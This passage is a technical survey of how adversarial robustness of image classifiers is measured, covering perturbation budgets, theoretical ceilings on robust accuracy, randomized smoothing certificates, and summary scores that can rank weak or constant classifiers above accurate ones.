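Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class in the image x. (This is a separate paper from the study of thirteen defences that Tramèr published the same year.) Now imagine a perfect classifier, which always gives the label that people would give. If ε*(x) is no larger than ε, the attacker can turn x into an image of another class. The perfect classifier then changes its label, as it should, and the evaluation records an error. Its robust accuracy is therefore

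A(ε) = share of test inputs with ε*(x) > ε,

which falls to zero as ε grows. A constant classifier keeps its 10% on ten balanced classes, so at large budgets it ranks above a classifier that never makes a mistake. Any model that is slow to respond to its input gains from the same error in the scoring.

A fairer score would count x as correct only if the classifier agrees with people on every recognisable image within ε. The perfect classifier would then score 100% at every budget. A constant classifier would be correct only on images of its own class that the attacker cannot turn into another class, so its score would fall to zero as ε grows. The score has to require the new label where people see a new class, because if it only discarded those perturbations, a constant classifier would keep its 10%.

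Nobody can compute this score exactly, because it requires a human label for every image within the budget. Researchers have instead measured the distance between images of different classes, or altered images and asked people what they saw.

### Distances between classes and the midpoint

Risse and colleagues measured the distance from each image to the nearest image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each dataset, along with half the ℓ∞ distance. Most of the figures come from 10,000 images. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

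| Dataset | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Half the ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 3.03 | 19.16 | 0.44 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.36 | 2.00 | 24.87 | 0.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 130.77 | 0.135 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.27 | 5.24 | 369.29 | 0.135 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 | 31.46 | 0.035 |

Every classifier must trade accuracy against robustness once the budget reaches half the smallest distance between two images with different correct labels. An attacker can then move either image to the midpoint between them, where any label is wrong for one of the two, as in the two-input example of Shaeiri and colleagues. Risse and colleagues instead set the threshold at the full distance, where an attacker can turn one image into the other, but this is twice as high as it should be.

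If perturbations are smaller than half the smallest distance between two images of different classes, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest image in the dataset gets every perturbed image right, because each one is still closer to its original than to any image of another class.

The conflict therefore starts at about 34/255 for CIFAR-10, not 69/255. For the traffic signs it starts at about 9/255, just above the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In ℓ2, the traffic signs' limit is 0.45, below the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5.

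At the usual budgets, perturbations are too small to create conflicts between classes in most datasets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and part of ImageNet, and found that the classes were separated by three to seven times the typical attack radius. By the midpoint argument, conflicts begin at half that distance, or 1.5 to 3.5 times the radius. Conflicts between images in the dataset therefore cannot explain why training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy.

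The smallest distance is a fragile statistic, though. It depends on a single pair of images, one of which may be mislabelled or nearly black, and adding images to the sample can only lower it. A single conflicting pair also reduces the best possible accuracy by only one image, or 0.01 percentage points on a test set of 10,000.

The whole distribution of distances matters more. In the CIFAR-10 sample, the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest image of another class ranges from 0.27 to 0.70, so at a budget of 0.35, half the largest distance, every image conflicts with at least one other. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives average ℓ2 distances for each class. They range from 4.33 for the digit 1 to 7.07 for the digit 0 in MNIST, and from 8.22 for deer to 10.91 for trucks in CIFAR-10. Halving the CIFAR-10 averages gives 4.1 to 5.5,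 about ten times the standard ℓ2 budget.

Even the distribution is not enough to determine how many errors are unavoidable at a given budget. Suppose ten cat images all lie within 2ε of one unusual dog image, and there are no other conflicts. All eleven images are in conflict, but only one error is unavoidable, because a classifier that misclassifies the dog can still get all ten cats right.

### The best robust accuracy any classifier could have

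Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to count the unavoidable errors for two classes. Link every pair of images from different classes that are at most 2ε apart. Then find the largest possible set of links in which no image appears twice, and call its size M. Every link in the set forces at least one error, and the links share no images, so there are at least M errors. A theorem about matchings guarantees that some classifier makes exactly M. On n images, the best possible robust accuracy is therefore

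A*(ε) = 1 − M/n.

In the example with the cats and the dog, M is 1. If two equally large classes can be paired off completely, A* is 50%, which a constant classifier also achieves. Optimal transport is the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, which here means pairing as many images as possible. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also computes such limits by matching.

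Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, with 2,000 training images per class. For CIFAR-10, where these classes are cats and horses, the ℓ∞ ceiling stayed at 100% up to a budget of about 0.2 (51/255) and was 50% at 0.5, as expected from the grey-image argument. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the ceiling was almost always 100% at budgets below 0.5. The CIFAR-10 ceiling starts to fall at a larger budget here than the 0.135 in the table above, probably because this test used only two of the ten classes and fewer images.

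The calculation is harder with three or more classes. Given three images from different classes, each pair may have a common point within reach even if no point is within reach of all three. An ordinary classifier can classify only one of these images correctly under every allowed perturbation, while one that answers at random can be right half the time on each. Dai and colleagues give each image a probability of being classified correctly, and require the probabilities to add up to at most 1 for every set of images from different classes with a common point within reach. Maximising the average probability under these constraints gives the ceiling. It allows for random answers, so no ordinary classifier can exceed it.

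They computed this ceiling for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 under ℓ2 perturbations, using 1,000 test images of each digit. The last column subtracts the 33.3% accuracy that a constant classifier gets.

| ℓ2 budget | Best possible robust accuracy | Lead over a constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 66 points |
| 2.5 | 98.5% | 65 points |
| 3 | 92.3% | 59 points |
| 3.5 | 78.2% | 45 points |
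| 4 | 60.1% | 27 points |

The ceiling falls slowly at first, then quickly once typical images begin to conflict. The slow start confirms that the few closest pairs have little effect on it. The ceiling also depends on the number of images. At a budget of 3, it was 91.2% with 1,000 training images per digit and 89.0% with all the training images.

The last column limits how much of a weak model's lead over an accurate one could be useful. At a budget of 4, no model can beat a constant classifier by more than 27 points, so if a weak model leads an accurate one by 40 points, at least 13 of those points must come from the accurate model doing worse than the constant classifier. The ceiling can also reveal a failed attack, because no model's true robust accuracy can be above the ceiling for the same images. If the measured accuracy is higher, the attack missed some adversarial examples.

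At the CIFAR-10 budgets discussed so far, the ceiling barely limits robust accuracy. The weak classifier that Shaeiri and colleagues trained had 16% robust accuracy at 32/255, just below the budget at which the first conflict appears in Risse and colleagues' sample. The ceiling at 32/255 is 100%, and a constant classifier scores 10%. The data allow the weak classifier's lead over models that score 1% or 10%, and would allow a much larger one.

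Dai and colleagues found equally large gaps elsewhere. On CIFAR-10 images of planes, birds and ships, TRADES reached little more than 40% accuracy at a budget where the ceiling was nearly 100% and a constant classifier would get 33%. The best certified CIFAR-10 models they found had 40% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 and 20% at 2, where the ceiling for all ten classes is still about 100%. Larger networks barely helped, and removing the training images that even the best classifier would have to misclassify didn't help either.

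Distance between classes is evidently not enough to make a problem learnable. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be far from every other class yet even farther from other images of its own class. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) found that models trained on smoothed versions of MNIST were less robust than models trained on other versions with the same distances between classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the ceilings on robust accuracy to other measures of error and proposes them as a benchmark for robust training.

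A more serious limitation of these ceilings is that they reflect only conflicts between images in the dataset. Many other possible images lie between two photographs, and people would assign some of them to another class. The correct label can therefore change at a much smaller budget than the distances suggest.

### Images that change for people but not for the model

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) tested this on MNIST by looking for invariance-based adversarial examples. These are the reverse of ordinary adversarial examples, since people assign the altered image to a new class while the model keeps its old label.

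Their attack does not use the model. It slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits to find a close match for a test digit. It then moves the test digit towards the match as far as the budget allows. One version changed each pixel by up to 0.3 in ℓ∞, the standard MNIST budget. The other worked in ℓ0 and changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered.

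According to the results table, people assigned a new digit to 55 of the 100 ℓ0 images and 21 of the 100 ℓ∞ images. The text gives 48 and 14, probably because it counts only images where at least 70% of people agreed on the new digit, whereas the table counts every image where the new digit was the most common answer. All the unaltered digits kept their label.

Tramèr and colleagues extended the experiment to an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, where the automatic attack changed the digit people saw in 37 of 100 cases. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. These edits changed the digit people saw in 26% of cases at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. An automatic search evidently misses many of the class changes that a budget permits.

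The next table shows how often the models' labels matched people's labels on the images that the automatic attacks had successfully changed. ABS has a generative model for each class and classifies a digit by how well each one can reproduce it. Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

| Model | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 33% | 51% | 80% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% | 58% |
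| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% | 47% |
| Adversarially trained in ℓ∞ at 0.3 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the undefended model did. Agreement is higher at a perturbation size of 0.4 than at 0.3 because a larger change is more likely to alter the model's answer as well. Only the first column is within the budget that the adversarially trained network was trained to resist.

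The ℓ∞ comparison at 0.3 uses only 21 images, so 33% means seven images. The comparison also depends on the undefended network, which in the 2019 experiment agreed with people on none of the ℓ∞ images, so that result gave no sign that robust training had reduced agreement with people. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of networks trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even those trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

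They also tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on the MNIST test set under perturbations of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's answers only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A model that never changed its answer would agree with people almost as often, since people kept the original digit for 63% of the first group and 12% of the second. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for some images where the perturbation has changed the correct answer.

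This model is not weak in clean accuracy. It can ignore such large changes and still classify clean images well because MNIST contains few images that lie between two digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that datasets have features that predict the label and survive large perturbations but do not define the class, such as the number of bright pixels, which helps identify an 8 in MNIST. When they added small rotations and shifts to the training attacks, the networks' labels matched people's labels more often, though networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

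Tramèr and colleagues experimented only on MNIST because no other image dataset had models with strong robustness at large budgets. For colour photographs, they rely on examples from other researchers. A change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25/255 have reliably misled human labellers, and changes of 32/255 can blend one class into another. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the models Shaeiri and colleagues trained at 32/255 may already be too insensitive.

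### Large budgets that respect human judgement

Even at a large budget, many perturbations leave the correct class unchanged, and an attacker can still use them. Addepalli and colleagues therefore defend testing beyond the usual limits, with conditions. On CIFAR-10, they treat changes of up to 8/255 as imperceptible and require the model to keep the original label. At 16/255, some altered images look the same as the original and others look partly like another class. The model should then give the label people would give, but any answer is acceptable where people cannot tell. At 32/255, the class often changes, and they consider robustness at that size irrelevant in practice.

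Attacks that preserve an image's true class are hard to find at 16/255. Gradient attacks on a robust model tend to make the image look like another class, because the model's gradients follow features that people also use to recognise objects. Addepalli and colleagues therefore use gradient-free attacks at this budget, such as Square Attack, which rarely produce a recognisable object of another class.

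This choice changes how large a weak model's lead appears. In the crossing described earlier, the weaker of the paper's two networks with ordinary adversarial training (trained at 16/255) overtakes the stronger one (trained at 8/255). At a test budget of 16/255, it leads by 11.0 points under a strong gradient attack but by 5.8 under Square Attack (32.25% to 26.47%). Up to half of its lead may come from keeping the old label on images whose correct label has changed. These figures are not enough to confirm this, because Square Attack is also a weaker attack and may miss more of the stronger network's errors.

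Their training method applies the same distinction. In half of the later training steps, the attack must keep the image perceptually close to the original, and the network must keep its prediction. In the other half, the attack is unrestricted, and the network's prediction may move part of the way towards a new class. Compared with a version trained always to keep the old prediction, the method raised clean accuracy from 77.16% to 80.24% but lowered accuracy under the gradient attack at 16/255 from 24.93% to 22.73%. Fixed-label scoring at 16/255 therefore favours the version that always keeps the old prediction, even though it is less accurate on clean images and less responsive.

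A single budget may also be wrong for many of the images in a test set. Addepalli and colleagues show that high-contrast images tend to keep their class at large budgets, while low-contrast images lose it at smaller ones, and they report results separately by contrast. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than others. Setting a budget for each image would be better, but there is no simple way to do it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always matched human judgment about which images belong together would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled image.

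The two sides agree more about budgets than their conclusions suggest. On CIFAR-10, neither objects to using 8/255 to test whether a model keeps its label, although Tramèr and colleagues warn that training even at small budgets can make a model too insensitive. Both consider 32/255 too large to assume that the correct label stays the same. They disagree about 16/255, which Addepalli and colleagues accept for attacks that preserve the class. On MNIST, the human labels are evidence against using 0.4 and cast doubt on 0.3, which Risse and colleagues had called reasonable based only on distances.

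Recent work has not settled how large a perturbation must be to change the correct answer. *TAROT* (2025), a training method for models that must work on several kinds of image, uses 16/255 in its main experiments and 4/255 and 8/255 in additional tests. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies large perturbations that leave a model's label unchanged. It notes that researchers have measured how human accuracy falls as images are altered, but had not applied those methods to such perturbations. For colour photographs, the evidence about the budget at which people change their answer therefore still comes largely from examples.

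## Single-number scores that can favour weak models

Leaderboards usually give each model a single number, its accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, but the ranking can change with the budget. Some researchers therefore use scores that cover every budget, such as the area under the robustness curve. These scores give a lot of weight to large budgets, where a weak classifier, or even one that always predicts the same class, can have the highest accuracy.

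### The area under the curve is an average distance

A test input x stays correct at every budget below its minimal adversarial distance d(x) and is wrong at every larger one. It therefore adds d(x)/n to the area under the curve, where n is the number of test inputs. Summing over all inputs gives

∫ A(ε) dε = mean of d(x) over all test inputs,

where the integral runs from zero to infinity and misclassified inputs count as zero. If the evaluator stops at an upper limit L, any distance greater than L counts as L.

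A few large distances can outweigh many errors in such an average. The classifier in the earlier ten-point example gets six points right and has an average distance of 6.5. A model that misclassifies nine of the ten points but has a distance of 70 on the last one has an average distance of 7.0.

With ten balanced classes and the ℓ∞ norm, a good model might have 93% clean accuracy and robust accuracy that falls in a straight line to zero at ε = 0.15 (about 38/255). The area under its accuracy curve is half of 0.93 × 0.15, or about 0.070. A constant classifier has 10% accuracy at every ε, so its area is a tenth of the upper limit on ε.

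| Upper limit of integration | Good model | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.046 | 0.006 |
| 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.100 |

The constant classifier scores higher once the limit exceeds about 0.70, although it is less accurate at every budget below 0.134. Half of its score at a limit of 1 comes from budgets above 0.5, where, by the grey-image argument, no classifier can be more accurate. With no upper limit, its score is infinite.

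Cinà and colleagues use the area to compare attacks on the same model, with an upper limit of infinity or the budget at which accuracy reaches zero. They warn that areas from different models are not directly comparable, because the models differ in clean accuracy. Dividing each area by clean accuracy would make the comparison worse, because it gives the average distance over correctly classified inputs only. A constant classifier then scores higher than the good model at every upper limit. Even at 16/255, it scores 0.063, compared with 0.050 for the good model.

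The median distance is less sensitive to extreme values. It is about 0.069 for the good model and zero for the constant classifier. However, it is zero for every model with less than 50% clean accuracy, so it cannot distinguish a useful weak classifier from a useless one.

### How randomized smoothing proves robustness

Proving the distances, instead of estimating them with unreliable attacks, does not necessarily remove the problem. Randomized smoothing is the most scalable method of proof, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) derives its exact ℓ2 guarantee.

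The method turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. To classify an image x, g adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, asks f to classify many such noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer. Let p be the probability that f gives this answer on a noisy copy. If p is greater than one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

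R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer of g. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and R is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5, for example, p = 0.9 gives a radius of 0.64 and p = 0.99 gives 1.16.

The proof looks for the base classifier that would be easiest to attack. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all base classifiers that give the top answer with probability p before the shift, the one that loses most has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, its probability of giving that answer is

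Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. Every other base classifier does at least as well.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most frequent class and another 100,000 to count how often it occurs. They then calculate a lower limit for p from the count, with 99.9% confidence, and insert it into the formula. The procedure abstains if the limit is one half or less. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026), which trains a second network to predict the result directly, reports that certifying 50,000 images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

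The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. No image can get a larger radius, even if its prediction never changes.

The certificate can also be far too cautious. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g gives the same label everywhere, so its true radius is infinite, but the certified radius at one point can be made arbitrarily close to zero. For a two-class linear classifier, however, the certificate gives the exact distance to the boundary.

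### More noise, less accuracy and larger radii

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on the robust accuracy of g, apart from the small chance of error in the sampling. Cohen and colleagues trained base classifiers on noisy images and found that more noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy on clean images. The table gives ImageNet figures, in per cent, from *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025). These figures match the original ones where the two sets overlap.

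| Noise σ | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57.2 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 28.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 26.0 | 19.4 | 12.2 |
| Constant classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The least accurate of the three networks has the only guarantees at radii of 2 and 3, and they are far above what a constant classifier would get. (The summary table of Cohen and colleagues credits the 19% at radius 2 to σ = 0.5, but that noise level cannot certify anything beyond 1.9.)

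The zeros come from the limit of 3.8σ, so they do not show that an attack would succeed. On ImageNet, the network with σ = 0.5 is still ahead of the one with σ = 1 at the last tabulated radius below its limit. On CIFAR-10, the order changes before that limit. The two networks are almost level at a radius of 1, with 23.7% and 23.8%, and the noisier one leads by 13.1% to 9.4% at a radius of 1.5. These figures are lower bounds, so the true curves might not cross.

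Too much noise can produce a nearly constant classifier. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, its accuracy was 98% on one class and zero on at least eight of the other nine. They attribute this to the shape of the decision regions. If other classes surround a class's region, larger noise pushes more noisy copies of its images across the boundary, so the region shrinks and can vanish. Training on noisy images reduces the damage but does not remove it.

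A constant classifier gets the best possible certificate because every noisy copy receives the same label. If it always predicts the majority class, its certified accuracy equals that class's share of the data at every radius up to 3.8σ, and the evaluator can make σ arbitrarily large without changing its predictions. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out that certified accuracy gives a majority-class predictor no credit where it is wrong. Such a predictor therefore can't score high on balanced data, but it still can when one class is very common.

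### The average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarize their results with the average certified radius, which is the mean of R over the test set, counting R as zero for images that g misclassifies or declines to classify. By the same argument as before, it equals the area under the certified accuracy curve.

Results from Mohapatra and colleagues show how much the average can favour a weak model. They trained and smoothed CIFAR-10 networks at several noise levels. The accuracies in the table's last column are derived by dividing the average over all images by the average over correctly classified ones.

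| Noise σ | Accuracy on worst and best class | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% and 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 42% and 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% |
| 1.0 | 21% and 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% |
| 3.0 | 1% and 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% |

The network with 18% accuracy has a larger average radius than the one with 82%. It ranks first among all the networks if the average covers only correctly classified images.

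Sun and colleagues prove that the average certified radius has no upper limit even for a constant classifier. For any target M and any confidence level below 100%, there is a number of noisy copies N at which a classifier that always predicts the same class has an average radius above M. The proof is short. With K classes, the most common one contains at least 1/K of the images. The classifier labels all of their noisy copies correctly, so each of these images has the largest radius that N copies allow, and the average is at least

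(σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)),

where α is the permitted chance of error. As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the expression grows without limit. (The formula that Sun and colleagues print for the required N has its fraction upside down, but the theorem is correct.)

The score grows extremely slowly with the number of copies. With σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies of each image, a constant classifier scores about 0.38 on CIFAR-10, less than any of the trained networks in the comparison. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies to beat the best of them, which scores 0.844. But raising σ to 3 lifts its score to 1.14 with no extra copies. Papers usually prevent this by comparing models only at the same σ.

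With two classes, the problem appears at ordinary settings. Using two balanced classes, σ = 1 and α = 0.001, Sun and colleagues compare a constant classifier with one that correctly labels 90% of the noisy copies of each image.

| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Right on 90% of copies of every image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

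The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice, although neither classifier changes. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier stays ahead because its average can grow without limit, while the better classifier's average cannot exceed 1.28. The better classifier has 100% clean accuracy, compared with 50% for the constant one.

### Gains on easy images, losses on hard ones

The average also increases far more for improvements on some images than on others. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7σ to an image's radius, as much as raising p from zero to 0.76. An image that g gets wrong contributes nothing until p passes one half, so raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 doesn't change the average.

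Sun and colleagues looked for this bias in training methods by reviewing 13 papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these customised their models and claimed the best results to date. Seven of the ten based that claim on the average radius, without an improvement at every radius. The table compares two such methods with the original noise training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1. MACER trains directly for larger radii, and CAT-RS treats easy and hard images differently. Certified accuracies are in per cent.

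| Training method | Average radius | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 | r = 2 | r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (2019) | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| MACER (2020) | 0.760 | 39.5 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| CAT-RS (2023) | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 | 20.6 | 16.1 |
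| Constant classifier | 0.381 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All the newer methods that Sun and colleagues tested had lower clean accuracy than plain noise training at all three noise levels. With the newer methods, more images had a p close to 1 and more had a p close to zero. Sun and colleagues also measured how strongly each image affected the network's weights during training. Easy images affected the weights 0.45 times as strongly as hard ones with plain noise training, and 4.28 times as strongly with CAT-RS.

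To test whether neglecting hard images is enough to raise the score, they built a training method that does so explicitly. Partway through training, it permanently discards images whose p is below 0.4 or 0.5. It then shows the network the images with the largest radii more often, and searches for noise that makes the network misclassify images it usually gets right. At σ = 1, the method discarded 42% of the training images but still achieved the highest average radius. It also ranked first at the two lower noise levels. On ImageNet, a simplified version achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier methods' improvement over plain noise training.

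Some of the gains are real, however. At a radius of 2.5, the newer methods have 14% to 16% certified accuracy, compared with 10% for the constant classifier and 2.3% for plain noise training. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made progress at large radii. Discarding hard images also does not always reduce accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding alone left clean accuracy almost unchanged (81.2% instead of 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at every nonzero radius in their table up to 0.75. The problem with the average radius is therefore that it hides a trade-off, and someone who expects large perturbations might reasonably prefer the models it ranks highest.

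### Replacements for the average radius

Sun and colleagues recommend choosing a radius, then reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels, with the number of noisy copies and the confidence level held fixed. Repeating this at several radii shows what a training method can achieve when the noise level can differ for each radius.

If the number of copies will vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test images, measured with many copies, such as 100,000. Anyone can then calculate certified accuracy under other settings without rerunning the network. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with 100 copies, 99% confidence and σ = 1 requires p to be at least 0.81. Their own CIFAR-10 network reaches this on 31.6% of images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy. One model counts as better than another only if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1,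 a larger share of its images has p above that threshold.

Under this rule, a constant classifier cannot win by having a large radius on one class, because any decent model beats it at low thresholds. But the rule does not rank the constant classifier last. At σ = 1, plain noise training has 9.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75, below the constant classifier's 10%, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Comparing the distributions also requires care when models use different noise levels, because the same p then gives different radii.

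No direct rebuttal of Sun and colleagues seems to have appeared, but researchers still use the average. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives how much the average radius drops when an evaluator uses fewer copies, and treats a small average as a sign of a poor classifier. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, and says more generally that practitioners lack clear criteria for judging certification schemes.

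### Scores relative to a pool of models

Scionis and colleagues apply the area idea to attacked models rather than certified ones. Their area score is the area under the measured robustness curve. To put it on a common scale, they imagine an ideal model, the defence frontier, which has on each test image the largest distance that any model in the pool achieves. The Defense Optimality Index of a model f is its area divided by the frontier's area:

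index of f = mean of d_f(x) / mean of the largest d(x) in the pool.

Both integrals run up to the budget where the frontier's accuracy reaches zero. The index lies between 0 and 1, and the best ℓ∞ score on CIFAR-10 is 87.7%.

The index has the same denominator for every model in the pool, so it ranks models in the same order as average distance does. It therefore does not correct for clean accuracy, although four of its developers had worked on AttackBench, which warned against comparing areas across models. The ranking can also differ from the ranking at the usual budget. In ℓ2, the CIFAR-10 model C8 has an index of 73.9%, against 58.3% for C4, although C4 is about eight points more accurate at a budget of 0.5. Scionis and colleagues themselves warn that the area does not show whether a model does better at small or large perturbations.

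Adding a constant classifier to the pool breaks the definition. Its distance is infinite on every image of the class it predicts, so the frontier's distance is infinite there too. On ten balanced classes, the frontier's accuracy therefore never falls below 10%, so no budget reduces it to zero and the upper limit of integration does not exist. If the integral ran to infinity instead, every model with finite distances would score zero, and the constant classifier's score would be infinity divided by infinity.

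An evaluator could restore the index by imposing a limit, but the choice of limit would then determine the ranking. Suppose the good model from the worked example is the only one in the pool, so its index is 100%, and that it is equally robust on every class. The table shows the effect of adding the constant classifier to the pool.

| Upper limit in ℓ∞ | Good model's index | Constant classifier's index |
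|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 97% | 13% |
| 1 | 43% | 61% |

The largest possible perturbation is an even worse limit in other norms. In ℓ2 it is 55.4 for CIFAR-10, which would give the constant classifier an average distance of 5.5, eleven times the standard budget.

Scionis and colleagues suggest fixing the reference pool and measuring new models against it. This solves most of the problem as long as the pool contains no constant classifier, because the upper limit stays finite. If the frontier fell in a straight line from 100% to zero, a new constant classifier would score 20%. The score would be higher if a few very stable images gave the frontier a long tail. Three of the 20 CIFAR-10 models in their current pool score between 1.3% and 13.5% in ℓ∞, so a constant classifier might well not come last.

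### Counting perturbations when accuracy is zero

At large budgets, many models have zero robust accuracy, so this metric cannot distinguish between them. *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (Olivier and Raj, 2023) proposes adversarial sparsity, which estimates how rare successful perturbations are at a given budget.

In ℓ2, the evaluator picks a random direction and lets the attacker use only perturbations of length ε within a certain angle of it. The score is the smallest angle at which an attack succeeds, averaged over about 100 random directions. If successful perturbations are everywhere, a small angle is enough. In ℓ∞, the evaluator starts with a random perturbation that moves every pixel value up or down by ε. The attacker may reverse the change to m randomly chosen values, and the score is the smallest m at which an attack succeeds. A higher score in either norm means successful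 perturbations are harder to find.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 networks with zero robust accuracy at both standard budgets. JPEG compression and spatial smoothing are older defences that clean up the image before classification. RICAP is a training method that joins pieces of different images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 sparsity | ℓ∞ sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.0% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
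| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74.0% | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| RICAP | 92.2% | 0.272 | 105 |

In ℓ∞, both older defences remove some but not all successful perturbations. In ℓ2, they do worse than no defence. RICAP improves both scores without adversarial training. A failed attack would inflate these scores as it inflates robust accuracy, so Olivier and Raj approximate the missing gradients of the image-cleaning steps.

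Sparsity also declines more slowly than accuracy as the budget grows. At large ℓ2 budgets where an undefended network and an adversarially trained one both have almost no accuracy, the trained network's sparsity is over five times as high. Its sparsity curve has an odd bump at 0.5, the budget used in training. Sparsity counts only perturbations that use the whole budget. Olivier and Raj suggest that training sometimes removes those of length 0.5 but leaves some shorter ones.

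The score is much less useful for comparing models whose robust accuracy differs. Olivier and Raj compute it only on images that the model misclassifies under attack. A more robust model resists attack on the images with the fewest successful perturbations, so those images drop out of its average and the more vulnerable ones remain. Among their adversarially trained networks in ℓ∞, the network with the highest sparsity, 277, has 81% clean and 47% robust accuracy. The next highest sparsity, 273, belongs to the network with the lowest clean accuracy, 74%. The network with the best robust accuracy, 66%, has the lowest sparsity, 202.

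For a constant classifier, the result depends on which part of the paper an evaluator follows. Under the formal definition, a perturbation succeeds if it changes the prediction. No perturbation can change a constant classifier's prediction, so there are no vulnerable images to average over. Olivier and Raj mention the alternative of giving the maximum score to images with no successful perturbation, which would put the constant classifier first. Unlike the formal definition, their algorithm checks whether the prediction differs from the correct label, so every image that the constant classifier gets wrong passes without any search and has a sparsity of zero.

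## Comparing models whose clean accuracy differs widely

Most single-number robustness scores ignore clean accuracy or correct for it badly. This matters most when one model's clean accuracy is far below the other's, as with a weak classifier. Researchers have tried several corrections and have disagreed about whether less accurate networks are naturally harder to attack.

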